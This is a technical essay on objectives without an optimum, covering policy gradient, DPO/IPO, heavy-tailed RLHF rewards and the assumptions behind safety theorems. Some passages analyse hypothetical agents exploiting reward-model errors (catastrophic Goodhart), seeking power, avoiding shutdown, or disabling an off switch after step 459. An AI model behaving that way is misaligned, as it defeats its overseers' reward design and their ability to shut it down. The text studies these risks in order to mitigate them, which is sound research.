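This larger number solves the equation with the supremum and infimum exchanged, as if the agent knew nature's choice in advance. Wang and Si prove that the same holds whenever both sides can always travel between all states and their sets of choices are compact, because the agent can use the history to do as well as if it had known. A stationary policy is optimal exactly when the two versions of the equation give the same α. In the example, they would if nature could choose any p from 0 to 1.

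### Continuous states

With infinitely many states, an optimal policy for discounted reward still exists under conditions much like those for an ordinary MDP. It is enough that nature chooses separately for each state and action, the set of actions is compact, rewards are bounded and upper semicontinuous in the state and action together, and the set 𝒫(s, a) of next-state distributions available to nature is lower hemicontinuous. This last condition means that whenever (sₙ, aₙ) converges to (s, a), every distribution in 𝒫(s, a) is the weak limit of some sequence of distributions pₙ in 𝒫(sₙ, aₙ). As with the predictor that reads the agent's policy, a pessimistic agent does not also need upper hemicontinuity, the other half of continuity.

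If v is upper semicontinuous, this condition makes the worst-case expectation of v upper semicontinuous in the state and action. The proof for ordinary MDPs then carries over and gives a stationary Borel policy that guarantees v*, the solution of the robust Bellman equation. Proving that no other policy guarantees more requires a measurable rule by which nature can pick nearly worst distributions. Such a rule exists if, for example, the sets 𝒫(s, a) are compact and vary continuously.

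The agent that pushes a ball towards a goal shows why the half-condition matters. Suppose nature decides whether the ball rolls there without a push. The agent can guarantee 1 − a with any positive force a but only 0 without a push, so it has no best force. The ball might stay put only at the limit, where the force is zero. If instead a push might fail but an untouched ball always reached the goal, not pushing would be optimal.

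## Training objectives that have no optimum

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise some value or lower some loss. An optimal policy may exist that no finite setting of the parameters can produce. The loss may also keep falling forever as the parameters grow. A look-ahead of fixed length or a goal with no deadline can make an agent delay forever, but a training objective can lack an optimum even when the agent makes only one decision.

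A computer can store only finitely many parameter settings, so at least one of them must have the lowest loss, but that minimum may depend on the number format rather than on the problem. Suppose an agent chooses between a good action worth 1 and a bad one worth 0, and takes the good one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is a parameter. The exact expected value keeps rising as d increases and never reaches a maximum. In 64-bit arithmetic, however, the probability rounds to 1 once d reaches about 37, and in 32-bit arithmetic at about 17, so all larger values of d tie for best. Gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that raises the value fastest, would need more than 10¹⁶ steps to reach 37 at a typical learning rate. The outcome of training in practice therefore depends on the objective as modelled with real-number parameters.

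### Telling a missing optimum from other failures

Training can also disappoint because the optimiser is slow or stuck, or because the objective doesn't measure what the designer wants. Different observations point to each problem:

| Problem | Typical sign | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing optimum | The objective improves ever more slowly while some parameter or log-probability keeps growing | Weaken a penalty on large parameters and see whether the solution keeps moving outwards |
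| Slow or stuck optimisation | The objective stays well short of a value known to be achievable | Start elsewhere or use another algorithm |
| Wrong objective | The objective improves while an independent measure of quality gets worse | Evaluate the policy by that measure |

In theory, the penalty check determines whether a loss has a minimiser. Let L be a continuous loss that is bounded below, and let θ_λ minimise L(θ) + λ|θ|² for λ > 0, where |θ| is the size of the parameter vector. If L has a minimiser θ*, then |θ_λ| never exceeds |θ*|, because otherwise θ* would have a smaller penalty and no higher loss. If L has no minimiser, |θ_λ| grows without limit as λ shrinks to 0. (If |θ_λ| stayed bounded along some sequence of λ tending to 0, a subsequence of θ_λ would converge to a minimiser of L.) For a large network, nobody can find θ_λ exactly, so continued growth is evidence that L has no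 minimiser, but not proof.

### Softmax policies

A softmax policy has a parameter θₐ for each action a and takes that action with probability proportional to exp(θₐ). With two actions, only the difference d = θ₁ − θ₂ matters, and the first action has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). If the first action is better, the optimum is p = 1. The set of all policies is compact and contains this optimum, but finite parameters give only probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) notes that the parameters must go to infinity to reach the optimal deterministic policy.

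This missing optimum does little harm in itself, because the policies converge to "always take the best action", which is optimal. In the button problem, by contrast, the limit is "never press", which is worthless. But the missing optimum does slow training. With rewards 1 and 0 and learning rate η, each step of gradient ascent raises d by 2ηp(1 − p), which is about 2ηe^(−d) when d is large. So e^d grows by about 2η per step, and after t steps the shortfall is about 1/(2ηt). For η = 0.4, the shortfall is about 0.0013 after 1,000 steps, when d is 6.7, and about 0.0000013 after a million, when d is 13.6.

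Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that the 1/t rate holds for any finite number of actions if the algorithm uses the exact gradient. If all K actions start with equal probability, the shortfall at this learning rate is at most 5K²/t. For large t it is at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the gap between the two highest rewards. The 1/t rate also holds for finite discounted MDPs if every state has a positive probability of being the starting state during training.

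The constant can be very large, and the problem is then slow optimisation. Mei and colleagues tried three actions with rewards 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy first moved towards the second action and needed more than 7,000 steps to move away from it. Both runs had the same objective, so the missing optimum can't explain the difference. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) construct discounted MDPs in which the number of steps grows doubly exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), even with exact gradients.

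A common remedy is to add an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness with weight τ. The optimum is then a softmax policy with finite parameters θₐ = rₐ/τ, and Mei and colleagues prove that training approaches it exponentially fast. However, this policy sometimes takes the worse action. With two actions and τ = 0.1, the probability of this is 0.000045 if their rewards differ by 1, and 0.27 if they differ by 0.1. By choosing τ, the designer decides that reward differences much smaller than τ hardly matter. Mei and colleagues also consider reducing τ during training, but have only partial results on how fast this converges.

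*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* instead uses a *log barrier*, a penalty that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches 0. The worse action then keeps a larger share of the probability, about 0.005 with a weight of 0.01 and a reward gap of 1. Limiting each parameter to between −5 and 5 gives d = 10, whatever the reward gap. Stopping early also keeps d finite, but its value then depends on the gap, the learning rate and the starting point.

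Real training relies on sampled rewards, which are noisy. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) reports that the effect of this noise is properly understood only for two actions, where a learning rate slightly below the gap Δ works well. With more actions, the learning rate may have to be of order Δ², which for a gap of 0.1 means 0.01 instead of 0.1, ignoring constants. The difficult case has two nearly equal good actions and many bad ones. The two good actions gain the probability that the bad ones lose, but at a higher learning rate, which one gets nearly all of it is a matter of chance. If the worse one does, the policy then changes very slowly. Lattimore proves the result for a continuous-time model. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) extends the bound on total loss at small learning rates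 to ordinary step-by-step training.

*Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves that in a similar continuous-time model, the policy converges to the best action at every fixed learning rate if no two actions tie. This is compatible with Lattimore's result because the policy can favour the wrong action for a time that grows exponentially with the number of actions. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) proves that a softmax policy trained on its own outputs, weighted by their rewards, also converges to the optimal policy.

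### Preference data that point one way

Developers often train language models on human comparisons between pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first fit a reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model to produce answers with high reward without moving too far from a base model. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer answer w to answer l with probability σ(r(w) − r(l)), where r is the reward and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

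Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, explain how: the best policy for a given reward has a known formula, so one can express the reward in terms of the policy. Let π be the model in training and π₀ the base model. For one pair in which people preferred w, the loss is

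L = −log σ(βh), where h = log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − log[π(l)/π₀(l)]

The number h measures how far training has shifted the odds towards w, and β > 0 is meant to control how close π stays to π₀.

If every comparison favours w, **this loss has no minimum at any finite h.** It equals log(1 + e^(−βh)), which is positive for every h and tends to 0 as h grows. For β = 0.1, it is about 0.69 at h = 0, 0.31 at h = 10 and 0.00005 at h = 100. Changing β only rescales h. A softmax model gives every answer a positive probability, so it can always lower the loss further. If we allow π(l) = 0, the loss reaches 0 for every policy that never gives l and gives w with positive probability, however small.

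Mixed preferences restore a minimum. If a share q of the comparisons favours w, the average loss is lowest when σ(βh) = q, which gives

h = log[q/(1 − q)]/β

For β = 0.1, this is about 22 if q = 0.9 and 46 if q = 0.99, and it grows without limit as q approaches 1. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) notes that data sets commonly contain only two answers per prompt, so a preference can look certain when it isn't. Even if 20% of people would have chosen l, a single comparison gives either q = 1 or q = 0. The fitted reward difference is then infinite, and no penalty for leaving the base model can offset it.

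Azar and colleagues proposed a remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes. Instead of a fitted reward, the model maximises the probability that people prefer its answer to one from a fixed policy, minus τ times a penalty for leaving the base model. A probability can't exceed 1, so it can't outweigh the penalty without limit. For recorded pairs, the loss becomes

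(h − 1/(2τ))²

For τ = 0.1, the loss on a one-sided pair is smallest at h = 5, which multiplies the odds of w against l by about 148. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives an explicit formula for the optimal policy when the true preference probabilities are known and every answer has a positive chance of being sampled.

The remedy makes h finite but doesn't determine the individual probabilities. Suppose the base model gives w and l equal probability. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.9933 and 0.0067 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.0148 and 0.0001, because the odds of w against l are 148 in both. The second policy puts 98.5% of its probability on answers that nobody compared. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) made this objection to IPO, and *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that a policy can minimise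 the IPO loss and still be arbitrarily far from the base model.

### Answers that become less likely

DPO also constrains only the odds of w against l, and in practice it often lowers the probability of both. Suppose both start with probability 0.01, and training reduces w to 0.001 and l to 0.0000001. Then h is about 9.2, and for β = 0.1 the loss has roughly halved, even though w, the preferred answer, is now ten times less likely.

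*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) found that during DPO training, the preferred answer's probability rose slowly and then fell, while the rejected answer's fell throughout. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the lost probability moves to answers outside the data. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO step trained on true preference probabilities should, in theory, raise an answer's probability when its true chance of being preferred exceeds the chance the model implies. But when training uses a finite sample of comparisons, as it does in practice, both probabilities often fall.

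Pipano and colleagues trace the drift to the penalty for moving away from the base model. For each answer, let t be its new probability divided by its old one. The standard penalty is the average of t log t over all answers, weighted by their old probabilities. For a single answer, t log t is lowest at t = 1/e, not at t = 1, where the probability is unchanged. The answers can't all shrink to that level, because probabilities must add up to 1. However, Pipano and colleagues prove that the same DPO loss follows from a penalty that covers only the answers in the data. If some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward as those in it, every optimum under this weaker penalty gives each answer in the data at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its original probability.

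Their alternative, SquaredPO, replaces t log t with (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. In effect, β rises as an answer's probability falls. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, SquaredPO reduced the drift and performed about as well as DPO.

SquaredPO changes which probabilities move, but it doesn't restore a missing minimum. Its derivation requires the slope of the penalty to go to −∞ as t approaches 0. With a one-sided pair, a model can therefore still lower the loss towards 0 by making the rejected answer ever less likely, so the training run still needs a stopping point.

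That stopping point also determines the effect of β. If training on a one-sided pair stops when the DPO loss reaches 0.1, βh is about 2.25, so h is 22.5 for β = 0.1 and 4.5 for β = 0.5. Capping h at H in the loss would make every policy with h ≥ H optimal. Assuming that 1% of the comparisons are wrong puts the minimum at h = 46 for β = 0.1. All three methods set how strongly the model should rely on a single comparison, which the data can't determine.

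### Rewards with heavy tails

The RLHF objective itself can lack an optimum if rewards are unbounded. Let U be the reward. The objective is

E_π[U] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π₀) over the answers that π gives. It is never negative, and it is 0 only if the two policies are the same. Let Z be the average of exp(U/β) under the base policy. If Z is finite, we can define π* = π₀ · exp(U/β)/Z and rewrite the objective as

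β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The policy π* is therefore the unique optimum, with value β log Z. If Z is infinite, dividing by Z no longer gives a policy. Restricting the agent to answers with reward at most M gives a finite Z that grows without limit as M rises, so the supremum is infinite and there are no ε-optimal policies either.

For example, suppose that under the base policy the probability of a reward above u is e^(−u), so the average reward is 1. The optimal policy has an average reward of 2 for β = 2 and 11 for β = 1.1. For β ≤ 1, Z is infinite and there is no optimum. If rewards are instead normally distributed, an optimum exists for every β > 0.

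A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the reward under the base policy is heavy-tailed, Z is infinite for every β. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that some policies then have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. For example, suppose the base policy gets a reward above u with probability u^(−3) for u ≥ 1. Raising the probability of rewards above 1,000 from 10⁻⁹ to 0.01 adds about 15 to the average reward and about 0.15 to the KL divergence. Raising the probability of rewards above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ also adds about 15 to the average reward, but only about 0.0003 to the KL divergence.

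This matters most if the extreme rewards are errors. Kwa and colleagues write U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the reward model's error. If X makes the reward heavy-tailed but V is light-tailed, a policy can earn an enormous reward through rare errors while its KL divergence and any gain in true utility approach zero. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In this case the objective is wrong and also has no optimum. Training may not end at such a policy, however. Other policies with a large KL divergence also earn very high rewards, and Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to produce one of them.

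Kwa and colleagues argue that if both parts are light-tailed and independent, and V is unbounded, the optimal policy's true utility grows without limit as β approaches 0. This assumes that an optimal policy exists for every small β. That assumption fails for the exponential distribution above, which their definition of light tails includes.

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. The rewards for 30,000 random strings and for 16,000 texts generated by a Llama model were mostly close to a normal distribution, though Starling's results on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35. These models were small even in 2024, so the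 results don't establish how the errors of later reward models behave. Kwa and colleagues expect that future rewards may have heavy-tailed errors, because heavy tails are common in real data such as financial returns.

### Is a finite list of answers enough?

A language model gives answers of limited length from a finite vocabulary, so it has finitely many possible answers. The largest reward and Z are therefore finite, so an optimum always exists. Kwa and colleagues accept this, but still count rewards as effectively heavy-tailed if the rewards get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well.

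The reply is right that an optimum exists, but the optimum may depend almost entirely on the most extreme answer. Suppose β = 1, one answer has reward 100 and base probability 10⁻⁶, and all others have reward 0. The optimal policy gives that answer almost every time, because e¹⁰⁰ × 10⁻⁶ is about 3 × 10³⁷. If a higher length limit adds an answer with reward 200 and base probability 10⁻¹², the optimal policy switches to that one. If these rewards are errors, the length limit determines which error the policy exploits. Checking every answer is infeasible, since there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts even at the short lengths that Kwa and colleagues searched.

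Clipping every reward at some maximum C guarantees an optimum for every β, because Z is then at most e^(C/β). It also treats all rewards above C as equal, which is harmless if those rewards are errors. But Kwa and colleagues note that a trading agent with clipped profits would have no incentive to increase very large gains or reduce very large losses.

Squashing the *average* reward doesn't have the same effect. Suppose the objective is σ(E_π[U]) − β · KL(π‖π₀) and rewards are heavy-tailed. The supremum is 1, and no policy attains it, but ε-optimal policies exist. Their KL divergence is at most ε/β, so if the true utility V is light-tailed, its average under these policies is close to its average under the base policy. As the score approaches 1, the policy therefore loses almost all the gain in true utility that training could have achieved.

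A limit on the KL divergence bounds the average reward if rewards are light-tailed, but if they are heavy-tailed, the average reward is unbounded under any positive limit. Early stopping always yields some policy, but which one depends on the extreme answers the model happened to sample.

### Optimal policies that jump

In control problems with continuous states, the best action can change abruptly with the state, but a standard neural network computes a continuous function. Suppose a car is heading for an obstacle. Its position s is between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and it can steer by any amount a from −1 (fully left) to 1 (fully right). Its reward is sa − (1 − a²). The penalty 1 − a² is 1 if the car drives straight and 0 if it swerves fully, and the term sa is positive if the car steers toward the side it is already on. The optimal policy steers fully right if s > 0 and fully left if s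 < 0, for a reward of |s|.

A continuous policy that steers left in some positions and right in others must drive straight ahead somewhere in between, where it loses at least 1. One that never drives straight ahead always steers to the same side, and it loses at least 2 when the car is at the far edge of the other side. Every continuous policy therefore loses at least 1 in some position.

The average shortfall can still be small. If all positions are equally likely, steering by ks, limited to between −1 and 1, loses about 0.0067 on average for k = 100 and 0.00067 for k = 1,000. No continuous policy attains the supremum, and the value approaches it only as k goes to infinity, as with softmax policies.

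A random policy does better in the worst position. The car swerves fully right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ks)) and otherwise fully left. These probabilities change continuously with s, but the car never drives straight ahead. For k = 100, the largest shortfall in any position is about 0.006.

Maggiolo, Nuti and colleagues (2025) discuss this mismatch in *Deep Hedging under Non-Convexity*. In deep hedging, neural networks learn to trade to offset the risk of a financial contract. The paper assumes continuous rewards, weakly continuous transitions and a compact set of actions. If actions are also one-dimensional, always choosing the smallest optimal action gives a Borel measurable optimal policy, so the measurability problems discussed earlier don't arise. But this policy may be discontinuous, and continuous policies may then fall short of it by a fixed amount in some states.

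The experiments compared deep hedging with a version of AlphaZero, which combines neural networks with a search through possible future moves. Each task involved five decisions, and the value of an action had at least two peaks. In the market tasks, trading cost 0.25 per share up to a maximum of 0.05. The table shows how many of 100 training runs found the best solution, which in the market tasks means the right peak for the first trade.

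| Task | Deep hedging | AlphaZero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learn a fixed sequence of actions | About 10% | About 85% |
| Match each action to one of two market states | 0% | 100% |
| Hedge in a market with nine possible prices | About 26% | 100% |
| Hedge in a market with continuous prices | About 13% | About 97% |

These failures came from optimisation getting stuck, not from a discontinuous optimum. A continuous function can pass through any finite set of points, and the first two tasks require correct actions at only a few points, while the count in the market tasks concerns a single starting state. AlphaZero's results show that better solutions were available. In the nine-price market, deep hedging chose each peak about as often as its random initial weights favoured it. Maggiolo and colleagues also prove that if trading costs are convex and the investor's utility is increasing and concave,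 the value of an action is concave, so it has no separate peaks at which gradient descent could get stuck.

Where the optimal policy does jump, a penalty on large weights keeps the network's response gradual, and stopping training early can do the same. In the car example, both keep k small. The car fails to swerve fully in the 1% of positions closest to the centre when k = 100, and in the closest 10% when k = 10. Clipping the steering to its allowed range does not prevent this, because straight ahead lies inside that range. The designer's choice of penalty therefore also affects how many positions the car may hit the obstacle from.

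## What safety theorems assume about optimal policies

Theorems about the safety of AI agents often concern optimal policies, because an optimal policy is a precise stand-in for a very capable agent. If no optimal policy exists, some of these theorems still apply and others become empty, depending on the kind of claim:

| Claim | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| The agent's total shortfall from the best value stays small | A finite supremum |
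| Every optimal policy has property X | An optimal policy (without one, the claim is true but empty) |
| Every ε-optimal policy has property X | A finite supremum, and a loss of more than ε for every policy without X |

### Regret bounds

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, measure an agent's regret against the best reward it could have guaranteed. In each of T rounds, the agent chooses an action a, makes an observation and receives a reward between 0 and 1. As in a supra-MDP, a model gives each action a set of possible distributions, from which nature can choose afresh in every round. If f(a) is the lowest expected reward of action a under the model, the regret is

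T · max f(a) − expected total reward

in the worst environment that fits the model.

This formula depends on the best action only through its value, max f(a), so if f has no maximum, we can use its supremum instead. For example, if naming a positive whole number n gives a reward of 1 − 1/n in every round, an agent that names t in round t has a regret of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T after T rounds. This sum is about 7.5 after 1,000 rounds and 14.4 after a million, and the average regret per round tends to 0.

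In each round, Appel and Kosoy's algorithm estimates a model, then picks the distribution over actions that minimises the largest regret among models it can't yet distinguish from the estimate. A near-minimum is enough, because if each choice is within η of the minimum, the regret bound rises by at most 2ηT, which is only 2 for η = 1/T.

For robust MDPs with episodes of fixed length, their regret bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes, apart from logarithmic factors, while the best earlier bound grew with the 2/3 power of that number. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient. Such a bound helps with safety only to the extent that the reward captures it. If the benchmark earns 1 per round, a regret of 1,000 over a million rounds still allows 1,000 complete failures.

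### Power-seeking theorems

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions in a finite MDP. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or carry on and settle in either of two others. The rewards 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these states in six ways. Carrying on is optimal in four of them and shutdown in two. The general proof also rearranges rewards, swapping those of two states to turn a reward function for which shutdown is optimal into one for which carrying on is optimal.

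"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines a state's power as the best value achievable from it, excluding the current state's reward, averaged over a range of reward functions and rescaled. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a final state has power 1/2, and a state from which the agent can move to either of two final states has power 2/3.

This definition needs only a supremum, but the claims about behaviour need an optimal policy to exist. Turner and colleagues define the probability that an action is optimal as the chance of drawing a reward function for which some optimal policy takes that action. If no reward function has an optimal policy, this probability is 0 for every action, so it cannot distinguish between them.

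For example, suppose shutdown is worth 0.5 per step, while an agent that carries on faces the cashing problem, where it can settle at step n for 1 − 1/n per step. Neither shutting down nor carrying on belongs to an optimal policy, because no optimal policy exists. Carrying on has the higher supremum, but an agent that always chooses the action with the highest supremum never settles, so it keeps its options open forever and gains nothing from them.

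Turner and colleagues restrict their results to optimal policies in finite MDPs, though they expect the main conclusions to generalise. They also show that optimal policies don't necessarily seek power. In one of their examples, the action that leads to more power is optimal with probability only 1/3.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption of optimality. They call a decision procedure *retargetable* from outcomes A to outcomes B if permuting its parameters, such as the utilities of the outcomes, can switch its choice from A to B. If every parameter setting that favours A has n permuted versions that favour B, and no two settings share a version, then at least n times as many permutations favour B as favour A.

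The result covers agents that pick the best of k random options, agents that choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility, and even agents that minimise utility. It doesn't cover an agent that makes the same choice whatever its parameters are.

A learning algorithm may also be too weak to be retargeted. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, DQN never gets out of the first room, so changing the rewards for items elsewhere can't make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms are more retargetable. They don't see how to apply their theorem to infinite, partially observable MDPs.

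### What an ε-optimal agent may do

ε-optimal policies exist whenever the supremum is finite, so it is tempting to replace "optimal" with "ε-optimal" in a safety theorem. But the theorem may then be false. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, restate the tail bound described earlier, by which two policies that agree for 459 steps differ in scaled value by less than 0.01 if the discount factor is 0.99. **An agent that acts optimally for 459 steps and then does anything at all is therefore within 0.01 of optimal.** Even if every optimal policy leaves the off switch alone, a 0.01-optimal policy may disable it at step 460. At one step per second, that is less than eight minutes after the start.

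Lowering ε to 0.000001 only triples the period in which the agent must act well, to 1,375 steps. Raising the discount factor to 0.99999 while keeping ε at 0.01 extends it to about 460,500 steps, or a little over five days.

Early behaviour is easier to control. Suppose there are finitely many actions and percepts, rewards are bounded and discounted, and all optimal policies share a property that concerns only the first n steps. Then for some ε > 0, every deterministic ε-optimal policy has the property too. The deterministic policies without it form a compact set, because a limit of such policies agrees with some of them for the first n steps. Value is continuous, so one of these policies has the highest value in the set. That value is below the optimum, and any ε smaller than the gap works. The gap may be tiny, though, and can shrink to 0 as n grows.

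Exact optimality doesn't determine an agent's behaviour either, because what an optimal policy does depends on the prior. Leike and Hutter show that, for any computable policy π, there is a prior that makes AIXI follow π unless π's expected value is very low. An optimal policy exists for every such prior. The prior combines the usual mixture of environments with an environment that behaves like the mixture as long as the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. If this added environment has 100 times the weight of the usual mixture, deviating is worth at most 0.0099, so AIXI follows π as long as π is worth more than 0.01 under the usual mixture.

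### Three repairs

A designer can require the policy to be ε-optimal after every history, with its value measured relative to what is still achievable. This rules out the agent that misbehaves from step 460. Some problems that have no optimal policy still have policies that meet this requirement. In the button problem, "press at the first opportunity from step 100 onwards" is within 0.01 of the supremum after every history in which the agent can still press.

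Such policies exist for every ε > 0 if utility is bounded and there are finitely many actions and percepts. The agent starts with a policy that is within ε/2 of the supremum. Whenever its current policy falls more than ε short of what is still achievable, it switches to one that is within ε/2 of the supremum from that point. Each policy is replaced with probability at most 1/2, since otherwise it would have been more than ε/2 below the supremum when the agent adopted it. The agent therefore switches only finitely many times, with probability 1.

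The requirement still allows small losses that recur forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, a tolerance of 0.02 and a reward of 1 available at every step, an agent may forgo the whole reward at every 69th step. Near-optimality doesn't prevent the agent from doing something harmful at those steps.

A designer can address the harm directly with an explicit constraint that forbids certain actions after certain histories. Every permitted policy then obeys the rule, however large ε is. If at least one action is always allowed, the permitted policies form a closed set, so an optimal permitted policy exists for discounted reward. A limit on risk can also work, such as allowing at most a 1% chance of ever causing a spill. The policies that meet this limit form a closed set for the same reason that "never" goals have optimal policies.

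A requirement to succeed eventually with probability at least 0.99 may not give a closed set of permitted policies. In the one-attempt problem, the agent can meet it by trying at step 100 or any later step. If an attempt carries a discounted penalty, waiting longer always reduces it, so no permitted policy is best. The main difficulty with constraints is that the designer has to know which actions to forbid and describe them in terms of the agent's history.

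A designer can also add a rule for choosing among the ε-optimal policies, such as taking the one with the lowest probability of a spill. With discounted reward, the ε-optimal policies form a compact set, so at least one of them has the lowest probability. The rule also applies to behaviour after step 459, where discounted value has almost no influence. Without discounting, the added rule may have no solution. In the button problem with ε = 0.01, for example, no policy satisfies "press as late as possible", although "press as early as possible" selects step 100.

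### Quantilizers

Some designs avoid maximisation altogether. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Jessica Taylor's work on the *quantilizer*, gives the example of an agent that must make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer has a base distribution over actions, such as those of human demonstrators. It ranks the actions by its objective and samples from the top fraction q of the distribution. For q = 0.1, it takes a random action from the best 10%.

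Quantilization doesn't require a best action. Suppose each action is a positive whole number n, with probability 2^(−n) under the base distribution and reward 1 − 1/n. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses 4 with probability 0.375 and otherwise chooses a larger number. Its expected reward is about 0.80, compared with 0.31 for the base distribution and a supremum of 1.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's guarantee. A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. If the objective leaves out some harm that averages at most k under the base distribution, **the quantilizer's expected harm is at most k/q.** For q = 0.1, a disaster that human demonstrators would cause once in a million tries therefore has a probability of at most 1 in 100,000. No other strategy that raises probabilities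 by at most the same factor has a better guarantee. A strategy that can take an action the demonstrators never take has no guarantee, because that action's hidden harm could be unlimited.

The designer has to choose q, and a best choice exists if k is positive and the objective is bounded, because the possible harm, k/q, grows without limit as q shrinks. In the numerical example, with k = 0.01, the best q is 1/8, which guarantees about 0.71. If k were 0, a smaller q would always be better.

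The guarantee assumes that the objective may overrate actions but never underrates them. Carey shows that if the objective can underrate actions without limit but overrate them only to a limited degree, either pure imitation or pure optimisation has a better guarantee. If both kinds of error are unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee.

In experiments on three simulated tasks, quantilizers achieved better true performance than agents trained to maximise a flawed objective. But they did much better than imitation in only one task, with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to a pinball game, which was one of the two tasks where they did worse.

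The main objection to quantilizers is that they limit useful actions as much as harmful ones. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantilizer with human behaviour as its base distribution is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. If humans would find a solution once in a billion tries, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 finds it at most once in a million.

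Repeated choices weaken the guarantee too. An agent that quantilizes separately at each of ten steps with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Quantilizing over whole policies avoids this, but whole policies are harder to sample. According to a reply in a comment thread on Forethought's newsletter, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

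### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea of a *satisficing* agent, which accepts any option that is good enough. In Turner and Tadepalli's version, the agent chooses uniformly at random among the options whose expected utility is at least t. If t is below the supremum of expected utility, some option qualifies even if there is no best one.

With infinitely many options, however, the agent needs another way to choose. In the number game with t = 0.99, every whole number from 100 upwards qualifies, and no uniform distribution exists over infinitely many whole numbers. Choosing with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the reward also fails because the exponentials sum to infinity. A base distribution solves both problems.

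A satisficer is guaranteed an expected utility of at least t, measured by its own utility function. Unlike the quantilizer's guarantee, this doesn't limit harm that the utility function leaves out. A satisficer may choose the same action as a maximiser, because the best option, if one exists, always meets the threshold. If t is the supremum minus ε, the acceptable policies are exactly the ε-optimal ones, including those that misbehave after step 459.

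Neither design removes the tendency to seek power. Turner and Tadepalli prove that their result applies to satisficers, and to quantilizers whose base distribution is uniform over a finite set of options. In the example with rewards 10, 5 and 0, a satisficer with t = 3 always carries on if shutdown is worth 0, and otherwise accepts shutdown half the time. Averaged over the six assignments, it carries on with probability 2/3, the same as a maximiser. A quantilizer with a cautious base distribution can avoid this tendency, because it can't make shutdown avoidance more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

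### Is a missing optimum an artefact?

One can argue that a missing optimum is a side effect of using infinity to simplify the mathematics, and doesn't matter for real agents. Only finitely many programs fit in a machine's memory, just as a neural network has only finitely many parameter settings, so one of them must be the best. The machine will also stop running one day, so its future is finite. Even in the idealised model, an agent can get within a billionth of any finite supremum, which on this view is close enough in practice.

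The best policy on a finite list may depend mainly on where the list ends, as it may when a language model's answers have a length limit. In the button problem, the best policy for a deterministic agent whose only memory is a b-bit counter is to press at step 2^b. With 10 bits this is step 1,024, but with 40 bits and one step per second, the agent waits for about 35,000 years. Because memory size determines when the agent presses, a theorem about the idealised agent doesn't automatically apply to a real one.

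The same gap can arise even when an optimum exists. Turner and colleagues describe a finite environment in which an agent can go left or right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, one leads to a fourth, and all the others lead to a fifth. An optimal agent has more options on the right. But there are 10 to the power 10¹⁰ actions, so an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two that lead to the third and fourth states, and going left gives it more power.

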